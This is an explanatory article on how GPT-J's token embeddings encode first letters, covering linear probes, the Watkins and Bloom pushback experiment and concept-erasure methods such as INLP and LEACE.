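# How far a language model's token embeddings can be pushed along interpretable directions

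## Token embeddings and the directions that probes find in them

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes how likely each possible next piece is. It first turns each piece of the text into an embedding, a vector of several thousand numbers. Training sets these numbers, and nobody decides in advance what any of them should represent. Researchers have still found directions in the embedding space that correspond to properties a person can see in a word, such as a capital at the start, the ending "ing" or a particular first letter. If a model relies on such a direction, shifting a word's embedding along it should change the model's answers about the word. Experiments have to determine how large the shift must be and how it affects the rest of the word's meaning. Most of the direct evidence comes from GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that the research group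 EleutherAI released in 2021.

### From text to vectors

Before a language model runs, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The same word can be split in different ways. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) illustrates this with GPT-4's tokenizer, which keeps "strawberry" whole when a space comes before it but otherwise cuts it into "str", "aw" and "berry". The paper's list of variants, which includes changes in capitalization and adjoining punctuation, uses 22 different tokens. A leading space is part of the token, so " peace" and "peace" are separate entries in the vocabulary. The model receives only each token's position in the vocabulary, and the position of " peace" doesn't show which letters the word contains.

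GPT-J has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the same list that GPT-2 and GPT-3 use. Its embedding table has a row of 4,096 numbers for each token, called the token embedding, or about 206 million numbers in all. To process a text, the model first looks up the embedding of each token in it. Training starts with random embeddings and adjusts them slightly at each step to improve the model's predictions.

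The token embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at each token position. GPT-J passes this vector through 28 layers. Each layer reads it, together with the vectors at earlier positions, and adds its own output:

new vector = old vector + layer output

After the last layer, the model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Each run through all the layers, called a forward pass, yields one new token, so a longer answer takes many passes. GPT-J handles word order inside its layers and adds no position vector to the embedding, so the residual stream at a token's position begins as only the embedding. Someone who replaces the embedding therefore controls everything the model receives about that token.

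Before a layer reads the residual stream, layer normalisation brings the vector to a standard size. For a vector x with 4,096 coordinates,

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − m) / √(s² + ε) + β

Here m is the average of the coordinates of x and s² is their variance. The constant ε prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned vectors that rescale and shift each coordinate (⊙ is multiplication coordinate by coordinate). Leaving γ and β aside, the output has length √4096 = 64 whatever the length of x. It depends only on the direction of the centred vector, so doubling x leaves it practically unchanged. The residual stream itself keeps its length, however. When embeddings grow unnaturally long, a layer's output therefore makes up a smaller share of the sum, and the next normalisation shrinks that output along with the rest of the sum.

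### Angles and distances in 4,096 dimensions

Since layers read directions, researchers usually compare vectors by angle. The cosine similarity of two vectors x and w is

cos(x, w) = (x·w) / (‖x‖ ‖w‖)

where x·w is the dot product (multiply matching coordinates and add up the results) and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

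Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, whereas in three dimensions they can easily form any angle. Suppose every coordinate of two vectors is +1 or −1 at random. Their dot product is then a sum of 4,096 coin flips, which typically lands within 64 or so of zero, while the largest possible value is 4,096. The cosine similarity of random vectors therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. A cosine similarity of 0.1, which would mean very little in a plane, is here about six standard deviations from the chance average of zero. The space can also contain a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions, so an embedding could in principle move a long way along one of them while its components along the others stay nearly constant. However, directions shaped by training may be less independent than random ones.

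Watkins (2023), in the forum post *Mapping the semantic void*, measured where GPT-J's token embeddings lie. Nearly all of them have a length very close to 2. Their centroid, the mean of all the token embeddings, is about 1.72 from the origin. The tokens' distances from the centroid also cluster tightly, with a mean of 1.00, a minimum of 0.06 and a maximum of 1.31. Watkins at first thought this was a special structure, in which the vocabulary lies where two hollow shells with different centres intersect, and drew it in three dimensions as something like a ring.

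Readers of the post pointed out that a single round cloud, off-centre, produces the same measurements. Suppose that the embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution around the centroid μ, with the same spread in every coordinate. The squared distance of an embedding x from any fixed point p is

‖x − p‖² = ‖μ − p‖² + 2(μ − p)·(x − μ) + ‖x − μ‖²

The first term on the right is the same for every token. The middle term is small because x − μ is a random vector and so nearly perpendicular to the fixed vector μ − p. The last term is a sum of 4,096 independent squares, which stays close to its average of about 1. Every token therefore lies at nearly the same distance from p, √(‖μ − p‖² + 1), so the cloud has a "shell" around every point in the space. The formula gives 1 when p is the centroid and √(1.72² + 1) ≈ 1.99 when p is the origin, which is the length that Watkins found. Watkins accepted the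 correction and added a note to the post.

The Gaussian picture is an idealisation. In a perfectly round cloud of this size, about 95 per cent of the tokens would lie between 0.98 and 1.02 from the centroid. The real band runs from about 0.9 to 1.1, with around 500 tokens further out and around 1,000 further in. Many of the innermost tokens are odd strings that hardly appeared in the training text. An ordinary word's embedding lies about 1 from the centroid, and almost no token lies beyond 1.3, which gives a scale for judging how far an embedding has been pushed.

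Token embeddings are not centred on the origin, so the angle between two of them depends heavily on where it is measured from. Two typical tokens are nearly perpendicular when measured from the centroid, but the usual formula measures from the origin. The embeddings then share the long vector μ, and the figures above imply a cosine similarity of about 0.75 between almost any two tokens. Researchers call this property anisotropy. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) summarises an early explanation, that rare and unused tokens push all the others in one direction. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that later work by Biś and colleagues found embeddings to be spread almost evenly around their own centre and attributed the anisotropy mainly to a common shift.

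The cause of the shift is less settled for GPT-J. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) traces it to Adam, the standard algorithm for updating a network's numbers in training. At each step, the embedding of the correct next token moves towards the model's final vector, and the embeddings of all other tokens move away from it. Under plain gradient descent these movements add up to zero, so the centroid does not move. Adam rescales each movement separately, so their sum is no longer zero and the cloud drifts. But the derivation assumes a model with one table for input and output, and it considers only the updates that come from the output side. GPT-J has two separate tables, and Watkins measured the off-centre cloud in the input table. The derivation as it stands therefore does not explain that cloud, though it may describe something related.

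### What a linear probe computes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's vectors to find out what one can read from them. The model itself stays fixed. A linear probe is the simplest kind. It computes one number from an embedding x,

score = w·x + b

with a weight vector w of 4,096 numbers and a single number b, the bias. If the score is positive the probe's answer is yes, and otherwise it is no. To train a probe for the first letter P, one feeds it the embeddings of many tokens with the correct labels and adjusts w and b until the answers match as well as they can.

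Linear probes are attractive because they give a single direction along which to push an embedding. The points with a score of zero form the decision boundary, a flat surface of 4,095 dimensions perpendicular to w. This boundary is |b|/‖w‖ from the origin, on the side towards which w points if b is negative. Moving an embedding parallel to the boundary leaves its score unchanged, while moving it a distance t in the direction of w raises the score by t‖w‖. The probe's score for the property therefore depends only on the embedding's position along w, which makes w a feature direction. A nonlinear probe, a small network with layers of its own, may detect the same property, but it does not give a single direction.

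### Letters in embeddings

Token embeddings contain information about spelling, which is surprising because a model trained on tokens isn't shown their letters directly. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, trained a small character-by-character model to spell tokens from their embeddings alone. It could spell up to a third of the vocabulary for the language models GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

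Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, tested more models on a simpler question, whether a token contains a given letter. They trained 26 nonlinear probes per model, one for each letter. They balanced each probe's data so that half the tokens contained the letter, held out about a fifth of the tokens for testing, and kept all forms of a word on the same side of the split. They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that contain the letter) with recall (the share of tokens containing the letter that the probe flags). GPT-J scored highest, averaging 93.7 out of 100, against 84.3 for GPT-2 and 67.6 for GloVe, an older set of word vectors. Probes trained on random vectors in place of GPT-J's embeddings scored 48.4, so the probes were not just memorising the vocabulary.

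Scores varied by letter. Rare letters such as J, Q, X and Z were easiest, with scores above 93, while A, E, O and U scored between 83 and 86. The reported average of 93.7 is hard to reconcile with these values unless the easiest letters scored well above the roughly 94 that later readers took from the paper's graph. Recall differed little by position within the token, at 95.2 for first letters and 94.5 for second letters.

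Kaushal and Mahowald also investigated how embeddings come to encode a word's letters. Grammar is part of the explanation. About 12 per cent of English words contain a "y", but 85 per cent of adverbs do, so an embedding that marks a word as an adverb also carries information about its letters. When they gave probes only grammatical categories, predicted from GPT-J's embeddings, the average F1 was 61.2, well above chance but far below the score with the full embeddings. They suggest that uneven tokenization is another part. A long word such as "dictionary" is split in more than 200 different ways in running text, counting its inflected forms and misspellings, and a model that has learned spelling can connect them all. As evidence, they trained simple word vectors on text with some of the splits randomised. A little randomness raised the letter probes' score from 63.2 to 66.0, but more lowered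 it again.

Their nonlinear probes for GPT-J had about 34 million trainable parameters each. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Watkins and Bloom (2023) trained 26 linear probes on the same question, with 4,097 parameters each. The linear probes' F1 scores were surprisingly close to those of the nonlinear probes, and were higher for the letters J, Q, X and Z.

The comparison favors the linear probes, though. Kaushal and Mahowald tested their probes on tokens left out of training, whereas Watkins and Bloom scored theirs on all 46,893 tokens that consist only of letters and an optional leading space, including the training tokens. A nonlinear probe can do anything a linear one can, so a linear probe that scores higher on the four rarest letters has probably overfitted, a possibility that Watkins and Bloom raise themselves. With 4,096 weights, a probe can pick out a few hundred tokens almost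 regardless of what they have in common. Watkins and Bloom set this concern aside because they wanted to know whether GPT-J uses these directions, not how well the probes would do on new words. That is reasonable for their question, but an overfitted weight vector also contains traces of the particular tokens it was fitted to, so pushing an embedding along it may change more than the information about a letter.

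### From "contains" to "begins with"

Watkins and Bloom wanted to find out whether GPT-J uses the directions, so they needed a question about letters that the model itself could answer in a single forward pass. They planned to alter embeddings, and later to switch off parts of the network, and measure the effect on the logits of one output token. An answer that builds up over many passes would make that effect harder to measure.

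The question "does this token contain the letter g?" did not meet the requirement. Watkins and Bloom gave GPT-J two worked examples and then asked, for example, whether " peace" contains a "g", with "Y" or "N" as the possible answers. The results were little better than guessing, since the model tended to answer "Y" to everything. Yet GPT-J could often spell the same words, or list their letters, when the prompt let it produce them one at a time. Watkins and Bloom suspect that it did better there because each letter it writes becomes input for the next pass, while a yes-or-no question allows only one pass. They did not test this explanation, but no rewording of the single-pass question worked reliably across many tokens and letters.

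The new prompt tests first letters instead and has three lines. The first is `The string " heaven" begins with the letter "H"`. The second has the same form, with `" same"` and `"S"`. The third contains the token being tested and stops right after the quotation mark that opens the answer, so the model's next token should be a capital letter. Adding more examples did not improve the results.

The change also reduced a confound from token length. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) points out that a long token is more likely than a short one to contain any given letter, and that embeddings also encode length. A "contains" probe can therefore gain accuracy by detecting long tokens, which earlier work had not controlled for. Length is much less useful for predicting which letter a token begins with.

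Watkins and Bloom trained 26 new linear probes, one for each first letter, ignoring case and any leading space. These reached higher F1 scores than the "contains" probes. All 26 biases were negative, probably because every class is a small minority. Even the largest class, S, has only 4,266 tokens, while 42,627 begin with something else. Each probe's weight vector is a first-letter direction.

The prompt to GPT-J requires a choice among 26 letters, while each probe gives only a yes or no. To compare the two, Watkins and Bloom dropped the probes' biases, computed the cosine similarity of each token embedding with the 26 first-letter directions, and predicted the letter with the highest similarity. This method was correct for about 98.7 per cent of the 46,893 tokens. Prompting GPT-J was correct for about 96.7 per cent of a sample of more than 20,000 of them.

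| Method | What it uses | Tokens tested | Correct first letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar of 26 first-letter directions | the token embedding alone | 46,893 | about 98.7% |
| Two-example prompt | a full forward pass of GPT-J | over 20,000 | about 96.7% |

The 2,132 tokens closest to the S direction all begin with "s" or "S", and they make up half of all tokens that do. The similarities are tiny, and for most tokens the correct letter is the only one of the 26 with a positive value. Letters later in the token also tend to rank high, so the directions do not reflect only the first letter.

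Results from other models are mixed. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, trained nonlinear probes on the embeddings of four newer models. On held-out tokens, the probes recovered the first letter with over 80 per cent accuracy in three models and did much worse in the fourth. They note in a footnote that a linear classifier could not extract the letters at all. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) found that a linear probe could read first letters from a word's own tokens in all 16 models they examined. It worked on words absent from its training data, and did better than predictions from the word's length or its unordered set of letters. Just over half of that signal was already in the embedding, and later layers added the rest. The two results may not contradict each other, because Hiraoka and Inui used single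 tokens of at least five letters, while Acharya and colleagues used common words that may span several tokens. Linear first-letter information is therefore probably common, but GPT-J's 98.7 per cent, partly a score on training data, is probably not typical.

### Why matching accuracy does not show use

The closeness of the two accuracies, 98.7 and 96.7 per cent, added to Watkins and Bloom's suspicion that GPT-J uses the first-letter directions to answer the prompt. A model with access to these directions would need only dot products and comparisons to do as well as GPT-J. This shows that the directions would be sufficient for the task, but it is weak evidence that GPT-J uses them. Any two methods with these accuracies on the same set of tokens must both be right on at least 95 per cent of them, however differently the methods work.

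If GPT-J simply picked the most similar direction, it should fail on the same tokens as the probe method. Watkins and Bloom report that the two sets of failures overlap fairly little. This is evidence against the simplest version of their hypothesis, but the directions could still be one of several things GPT-J uses.

A probe may also find something other than the property it was trained to predict, because training rewards any pattern that predicts the label. The four tokens that Kaushal and Mahowald's probe for "y" was most confident about were "lly", " selectively", " subtly" and " mechanically", which suggests that it had partly learned to detect adverbs. A first-letter direction may likewise combine the letter with other properties that correlate with it in the vocabulary. Even if the direction encodes only the letter, the rest of the network might not use it, and might instead get the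 letter from another part of the embedding. For reasons like these, Acharya and colleagues make no causal claim from their probes, even though they control for far more than the GPT-J study did.

Testing whether a model uses a direction found by a probe requires changing the vector and observing the output. *A is for Absorption* (2024) does this for first letters deeper inside other models. It switches off individual features and measures how far the logit of the correct letter falls relative to the average logit of the wrong ones. The first-letter prompt allows a simpler test for GPT-J's embeddings. One removes the component along the P direction from the embedding of " peace" and substitutes the altered vector for the original in the third line of the prompt, leaving everything else unchanged. The P probe's score then equals its bias, which is negative, so the probe must classify the vector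 as not P. If GPT-J relied on the same boundary, it would stop outputting "P".

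## Removing a first letter by pushing the embedding back

Deleting the first-letter component from a token's embedding, such as the P component from " peace", does not change GPT-J's answer for most tokens. Watkins and Bloom therefore subtracted the component several times, so that the embedding pointed away from its first letter's direction. Their post, *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings*, reports how much they had to subtract before the answer changed and which letters GPT-J then gave.

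### Projection, reflection and pushback

Let x be a token embedding and w the first-letter direction for that token's own first letter. The embedding is the sum of a part parallel to w and a part perpendicular to it:

x = x_par + x_perp, with x_par = (x·w / ‖w‖²) w

The intervention subtracts the parallel part k times:

x* = x − k·x_par = x_perp + (1 − k)·x_par

The pushback coefficient is k. With k = 0, x is unchanged. With k = 1, the parallel part disappears, which projects x onto the flat surface through the origin perpendicular to w. With k = 2, the parallel part has its original length but points the opposite way, so x* is the mirror image of x in that surface. Larger values move x* farther from the surface on that side. The perpendicular part stays the same for every k, so any information it contains about the letter remains.

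Write c for the original cosine similarity of x and w. The parallel part then has length |c|‖x‖ and the perpendicular part has length √(1 − c²)‖x‖, so the new similarity is

cos(x*, w) = (1 − k)c / √(1 − c² + (1 − k)²c²)

For a token with positive c, the edited embedding's cosine similarity with the first-letter direction is c at k = 0, zero at k = 1 and −c at k = 2, and it approaches −1 as k grows. The embedding moves a distance of k|c|‖x‖, so the same k moves two tokens by different distances if they start with different amounts of the first-letter direction.

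Suppose a token beginning with P has an embedding of length 2, which is typical for GPT-J, and a cosine similarity of 0.05 with the P direction. The 0.05 is invented, but real similarities are also very small.

| k | Component along w | Cosine similarity with w | Distance moved | New length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| 2 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
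| 5 | −0.40 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 2.04 |
| 11 | −1.00 | −0.45 | 1.10 | 2.23 |
| 17 | −1.60 | −0.63 | 1.70 | 2.56 |
| 29 | −2.80 | −0.81 | 2.90 | 3.44 |

Projection moves this embedding by a tenth of the usual distance between a token and the centroid. Reflection moves it twice as far, which is still a small step. By k = 29, however, the vector has moved nearly three times that usual distance and points mostly opposite to w, so it no longer resembles the embedding of any real token.

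### How GPT-J's answers changed

Watkins and Bloom first ran the first-letter prompt with projected embeddings for just over 1,000 tokens, drawn at random from the same 46,893 as before. GPT-J still gave the correct letter for about 94.5 per cent of them.

The prompt also fails on about 3.3 per cent of tokens with unaltered embeddings, so projection added only about two percentage points to the error rate. The sampling error for a sample of this size is about 0.7 points, so this small increase is probably real. Half of the wrong answers matched the token's second letter, which Watkins and Bloom found promising. But given the baseline error rate, more than half of the wrong answers might have been wrong without the intervention, and their post doesn't list the letters GPT-J gives when it fails on unaltered embeddings.

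The probes classify every projected token as not starting with its original first letter. If GPT-J used the probes' decision boundaries, its accuracy should therefore have collapsed, but it did not. Watkins and Bloom conclude that GPT-J makes some use of the directions but does not use those boundaries.

Reflection had a much clearer effect. GPT-J gave a wrong first letter for 265 of 1,052 tokens (25.2 per cent), and 91 per cent of these wrong answers matched another letter in the token, most often the second. It still answered correctly for the other three quarters, even though reflection had made their embeddings point as far away from their first letter's direction as they had originally pointed towards it.

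For the main experiment, Watkins and Bloom ran the prompt on the same number of tokens with k set to 0, 1, 2, 5 and then every third value up to 29. They call this choice rather arbitrary and explain that running so many prompts was expensive. If a token's answer is correct at k = 2 and wrong at k = 5, these coarse steps don't show where in between it changed.

For the token " neg", GPT-J still answered "N" after reflection, but at k = 5 it answered "E", the second letter. For " administration", the answer changed from "A" to "D" at k = 11. For " car", it changed from "C" to "R" at k = 17, skipping the "A". The answer for " losing" also changed at k = 17, but to "C", which is not in the word.

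The answer changed for nearly all tokens within the tested range, although the k needed varied widely. According to the post, tokens such as " contact", which kept its "C" even at k = 29, are rare. The post's percentages for the first wrong letter add up to 99.3. If these are shares of the whole sample, at most about seven of the 1,052 tokens kept their letter throughout.

### Why projection removes so little

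Most tokens have a slightly negative cosine similarity with the directions of letters they don't begin with. An embedding projected to have zero similarity with its own first letter's direction therefore still points more towards that letter than a typical token with a different first letter does. In a choice among 26 letters, the original letter still has the highest similarity if the other 25 are all below zero.

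Watkins and Bloom projected all 46,893 embeddings and reapplied their nearest-direction rule, which chooses the most similar of the 26 directions. The rule still gave the correct letter for 74.4 per cent of them. For example, the original embedding of the token " Meg" has a positive similarity only with the M direction, so M still ranks first when projection reduces that similarity to zero. The rule gave a different letter for the other 12,005 tokens. Nearly all of these must have had a positive similarity with some other direction, whose letter then moved into first place.

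Projecting out one letter can also change the similarities with the others. If w_A is the direction for A, the new dot product is

x*·w_A = x·w_A − k(x·w)(w·w_A) / ‖w‖²

When w and w_A are perpendicular, the last term is zero and A's score doesn't change. When the angle between them is slightly more than 90 degrees, pushing the embedding away from P moves it towards A. This may happen for some pairs of letters, since no token begins with both, but the post doesn't report the angles. The effect would be slight at k = 1 but could become important at large k, because x* then points almost exactly opposite to w and its similarities depend less on which token it came from.

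The nearest-direction rule accounts for some of the weakness of projection, but GPT-J withstands the interventions much better than the rule does.

| Intervention | Nearest-direction rule wrong | GPT-J wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | about 1.3% | about 3.3% |
| Projection (k = 1) | 25.6% | about 5.5% |
| Reflection (k = 2) | about 97.5% | 25.2% |

At k = 5 the rule is correct for only 0.5 per cent of tokens, compared with about 4 per cent for random guessing, because the true letter has usually dropped to the bottom of the ranking. Watkins and Bloom estimate that GPT-J's answers change at values of k about four times as large as those at which the rule fails. They infer that GPT-J uses the similarities together with other mechanisms. The evidence for other mechanisms is stronger than the evidence that GPT-J uses the similarities. Reversing the embedding's component along w leaves most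 answers intact, so GPT-J must be able to get the letter from something else. The table does not show that GPT-J compares 26 similarities at any point.

The experiment recorded only the letter to which GPT-J gave the highest logit, so an intervention that halved the correct letter's lead would count as having no effect. Projection may have weakened the evidence for the first letter in many tokens without changing the answer. Comparing the logits before and after projection would have shown whether it did.

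*A is for Absorption* reports a test of this more sensitive kind on Gemma-2-2B, a newer model. The test uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild the model's activations from a small number of active parts, called latents. In the third layer, one latent that responds to variants of the word "short" had a large effect on the logit for "S" when the model processed " short", although the latent's cosine similarity with the probe direction for "starts with S" was only 0.12. Projecting that direction out of the latent left it with no significant effect on the logit, so a small component along the probe direction accounted for nearly all of the effect. But the case study covers only one latent and one word, and the experimenters did not project the direction out of the whole activation, so the rest of the activation could still have contained information about the letter.

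### What concept-erasure methods do differently

Concept erasure is the study of how to remove a property from a set of vectors. Much of this work aims to keep classifiers from using attributes such as gender. A single projection sets the component along one direction to zero, but the property may lie along several directions, and zero may be the wrong value. Concept erasure methods address both problems.

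*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) dealt with the first weakness. Its method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier for the property and projects the classifier's direction out of every vector. A new classifier can often still recover the property after one projection, so INLP repeats both steps on the projected vectors until no linear classifier does better than guessing. Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on GloVe vectors for words with a strong male or female association. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first, but after 35 rounds accuracy had fallen to 49.3 per cent, about chance. In their experiments, gender occupied dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions.

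If first letters are similar, projecting out one probe direction would leave plenty of linear information about the letter in the embedding. Training a second set of probes on the projected embeddings would test this, but Watkins and Bloom don't report doing so. Overfitting may also have tilted the probe's weight vector away from the direction that most strongly represents the letter.

Even INLP removes only information that a linear classifier can detect. After the 35 rounds, a small nonlinear network still identified the gender association of 85 per cent of the words. GPT-J's layers are nonlinear too, so it might recover a first letter that no linear probe could detect.

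Other methods choose the direction from averages instead of training a classifier. Mean Projection takes the average vector of one class, subtracts the average of all the other vectors, and projects out the difference. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection hid the class from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The projection also disturbed the remaining space less, as measured by changes in the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words.

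*LEACE* (2023) supplied the theory for this approach. It proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average vector. This holds for every standard way of scoring a classifier in which the penalty is a convex function of its output. A method therefore has to make the averages equal, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does so with the smallest possible average change to the vectors:

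r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all the vectors. The matrix W whitens them, rescaling them to have the same spread in every direction. P picks out the directions along which the classes differ on average after whitening, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula subtracts from x only the part of its offset from the mean that correlates with the property. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for a yes-or-no property, the formula removes at most one direction in the whitened space.

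The simplest case brings out the difference from Watkins and Bloom's projection. Suppose that the embeddings form a perfectly round cloud, and that the class averages differ along w. Whitening then has no effect on directions, and with û for the vector of length 1 along w, the two operations are:

projection: x − (x·û)û

LEACE: x − ((x − μ)·û)û

Projection sets the component along w to zero, while LEACE sets it to the value at the mean. Since only a small share of tokens begins with any one letter, that mean is close to the average of the tokens that begin with other letters. Reaching it by pushback would take

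k = 1 − (μ·w) / (x·w)

The P token in the earlier illustration had a component of 0.10, so if the mean had a component of −0.04, also an invented value, the required k would be 1.4. This explains why the nearest-direction rule usually fails at a k only slightly above 1. It does not fully explain GPT-J's behaviour, because most of the model's answers were still correct at k = 2, where a typical embedding would already be past the mean.

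LEACE would be a much stronger intervention if applied to all 26 first letters at once. The differences between the 26 class averages span up to 25 directions, and LEACE would remove all of them from every token. If GPT-J could still name the first letter afterwards, it would have to be using something that no linear classifier could detect under the usual scoring. However, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can still be informative about rankings when the class averages are equal. For example, a class that usually scores slightly above the mean and occasionally far below it can have the same average as a class that always scores exactly at the mean, yet usually rank higher. The first-letter prompt depends on a ranking, since GPT-J outputs the letter with the highest logit.

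Pushback with k above 1 differs from erasure in a more basic way. Erasure is meant to make the altered vectors uninformative about the property, while a reflected embedding contains as much information as the original, because a second reflection restores it exactly. Reflecting all the tokens beginning with P would move their average component along w to the opposite side of the other tokens' average, where a new probe could learn to recognise them. Reflection replaces evidence for P with evidence against P, and larger values of k make that evidence stronger than in any real token.

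*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) had already used a similar intervention to make a model's vectors encode that a word was inside or outside a relative clause. It found the relevant directions with INLP, reversed the sign of each vector's components along them where necessary, and multiplied those components by a positive number α. With a single direction and a vector that starts on the positive side, the result is x_perp − α·x_par, which is pushback with k = 1 + α. The 2021 rule depended on which side of the boundary each vector started on. The GPT-J formula does not, so a token that starts with a negative similarity to its own letter would end up with a positive similarity to it once k exceeded 1. Such tokens are presumably rare, since the true letter is usually the one with a positive similarity.

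### The wrong letters

Watkins and Bloom recorded the letter GPT-J gave at the smallest tested k for which it stopped giving the correct one. These letters depended strongly on the token's spelling, which suggests that pushback does not simply make the embedding unreadable. If it did, one would expect GPT-J to answer with arbitrary letters, or with the same few common letters for every token.

| First wrong answer | Share of tokens |
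|---|---|
| Second letter of the token | 41.7% |
| Third letter | 24.3% |
| Fourth letter | 10.7% |
| Fifth letter | 5.4% |
| Sixth to eighth letter | 3.5% |
| A letter not in the token | 13.7% |

A guess spread evenly over the 25 wrong letters would match the second letter about 4 per cent of the time. Uneven letter frequencies would raise this figure, but hardly to 42 per cent. The total share of answers that match any letter in the token, about 86 per cent, is harder to assess, because always guessing "E" would be right for many English words and the post doesn't compare its results with that strategy.

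The shares roughly halve with each later position. Part of this decline must come from token length, because many tokens have no fifth or sixth letter for GPT-J to give. Watkins and Bloom did not adjust for this, so the influence of the letters may decline more slowly than the shares in the table do. The drop from second to third letter is probably the most reliable part of the pattern, because few tokens have only two letters.

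The nearest-direction rule may explain this. The directions for a token's later letters already tend to rank high in unaltered embeddings. A probe for words beginning with "E" may have picked up a more general signal for an "E" near the start of a word. When the N direction no longer ranks first for " neg", the next-ranked letter replaces it, and this is often the token's second letter. If so, an embedding contains evidence for several letters, strongest for the earliest ones, and the prompt normally brings out the first.

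The rule only partly reproduces the pattern. After projection, about two thirds of its wrong answers matched another letter in the token. After reflection the share fell to 56 per cent, with the second letter accounting for 29 per cent. The share probably fell because projection changes the rule's answer only when another letter has a fairly high similarity, whereas reflection changes it for almost every token, including those in which all the other similarities are weak and the highest may be due to chance. After reflection, 91 per cent of GPT-J's wrong answers matched another letter in the token, so GPT-J must use better information about the later letters than the ranking of the 26 directions provides, as it does for the first letter.

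The extra information could come from other parts of the embedding or from later layers. Hiraoka and Inui found evidence for both in newer models. Their probes recovered a token's characters from its embedding less and less accurately from the first position to the fifth. Yet when prompted with examples of spelling, all four models gave the correct fifth character more than 70 per cent of the time. The later characters became much easier to read partway through the network, at around 45 per cent of the depth in LLaMA3-8B. If GPT-J works similarly, an "E" in response to the altered " neg" could come from evidence already in the embedding or from a later layer that identifies the token and reconstructs its spelling, and the pushback results are consistent with both.

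The answers that match no letter in the token may have a different cause. At large k the embedding points mostly against w, and the letter closest to that opposite direction is the same for every token with a given first letter. Late changes such as the "C" for " losing" might therefore depend more on the L direction than on the word. The post does not check whether tokens with the same first letter converge on the same wrong answer as k increases, which would test this explanation.

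### Random directions and replication

Since pushback moves an embedding a long way at large k, some of the changed answers may result from the distance moved rather than the direction. The natural control is to move the same embeddings equally far in random directions and ask for the first letter again. Watkins and Bloom pushed embeddings along random directions to see how GPT-J's definitions of words changed, but they don't report testing how this affects its answers about first letters.

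Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, show how much this control can matter. They erased grammatical information from the vectors of BERT, an older language model, and measured how often it still predicted the correct word. Its accuracy was 94 per cent without any intervention. Using INLP to remove information about grammatical relations took 779 projections and reduced the accuracy to 8.7 per cent. Removing 779 random directions reduced it even further, to 4.7 per cent, so the drop under INLP is not good evidence that BERT relies on the information. Mean Projection removed the same information with only 41 directions and reduced the accuracy to 79.5 per cent. Removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0 per cent, so this smaller drop could be attributed to the loss of grammatical information.

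Pushback alters only one direction, so it is closer to the 41 projections than to the 779, but it can move the embedding much further than a projection does. The illustrative token from earlier gives a rough idea of what a random push would do. In 4,096 dimensions, a random displacement of length d has a component of about d/64 along any fixed direction. At k = 5, pushback moves the token by 0.5, all of it along w. A random push of that length would typically change the component along w by only 0.008, so it would hardly affect the letter directions. A random push of 2.9, the distance for k = 29, would increase the embedding's length from 2 to about 3.5. Layer normalisation would then shrink everything in the original embedding, including the letter, to a little under 60 per cent of its usual size.

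The answers that changed at k = 2 or k = 5 are therefore the best evidence that the first-letter direction itself matters, and those that changed only at k = 20 or more are the weakest. The high share of second letters also suggests that the effect is specific to that direction, as does a related experiment in which adding the direction of a different letter usually made GPT-J answer with that letter. A control that pushes each token along many random directions would still be worth running. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) warns that results vary so much between random directions that a single random baseline can mislead.

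No one appears to have published a replication of the pushback experiment on a current model. The closest work in subject is by Hiraoka and Inui, who studied LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Amber-6.7B but did not alter the embeddings to see whether the models' answers changed. Because their linear classifiers failed, an attempt to repeat the experiment on those models might not find a usable direction to start with. The figures for projection, reflection and pushback all come from one model, one prompt and a single set of 26 probes.

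## Why some tokens keep their letter longer than others

In the pushback experiment, GPT-J stopped giving "H" as the first letter of " hatred" at coefficient k = 2 and "W" as the first letter of "write" at k = 14, but it still gave "C" for " contact" at k = 29. A token's switching threshold is the smallest tested k at which the answer is wrong. These thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten. Part of the difference may arise because the same k moves some embeddings much further than others.

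### The distribution of thresholds

Watkins and Bloom looked for the threshold of each of their 1,052 tokens. The most common values were around k = 5, which they describe as roughly the best setting for preventing GPT-J from identifying a token's first letter.

The tests were widely spaced, so they locate each threshold only roughly, which also affects the shape of the distribution. Between k = 1 and k = 2, the error rate rose by about 20 percentage points, from 5.5 to 25.2 per cent. The step from k = 2 to k = 5 is three times as wide, so the error rate would have to rise by about 59 points for thresholds to be equally dense there. That would require nearly four fifths of the tokens that had not switched by k = 2 to switch by k = 5. If fewer did, thresholds are denser between 1 and 2, and the peak at 5 is partly an effect of the wider step.

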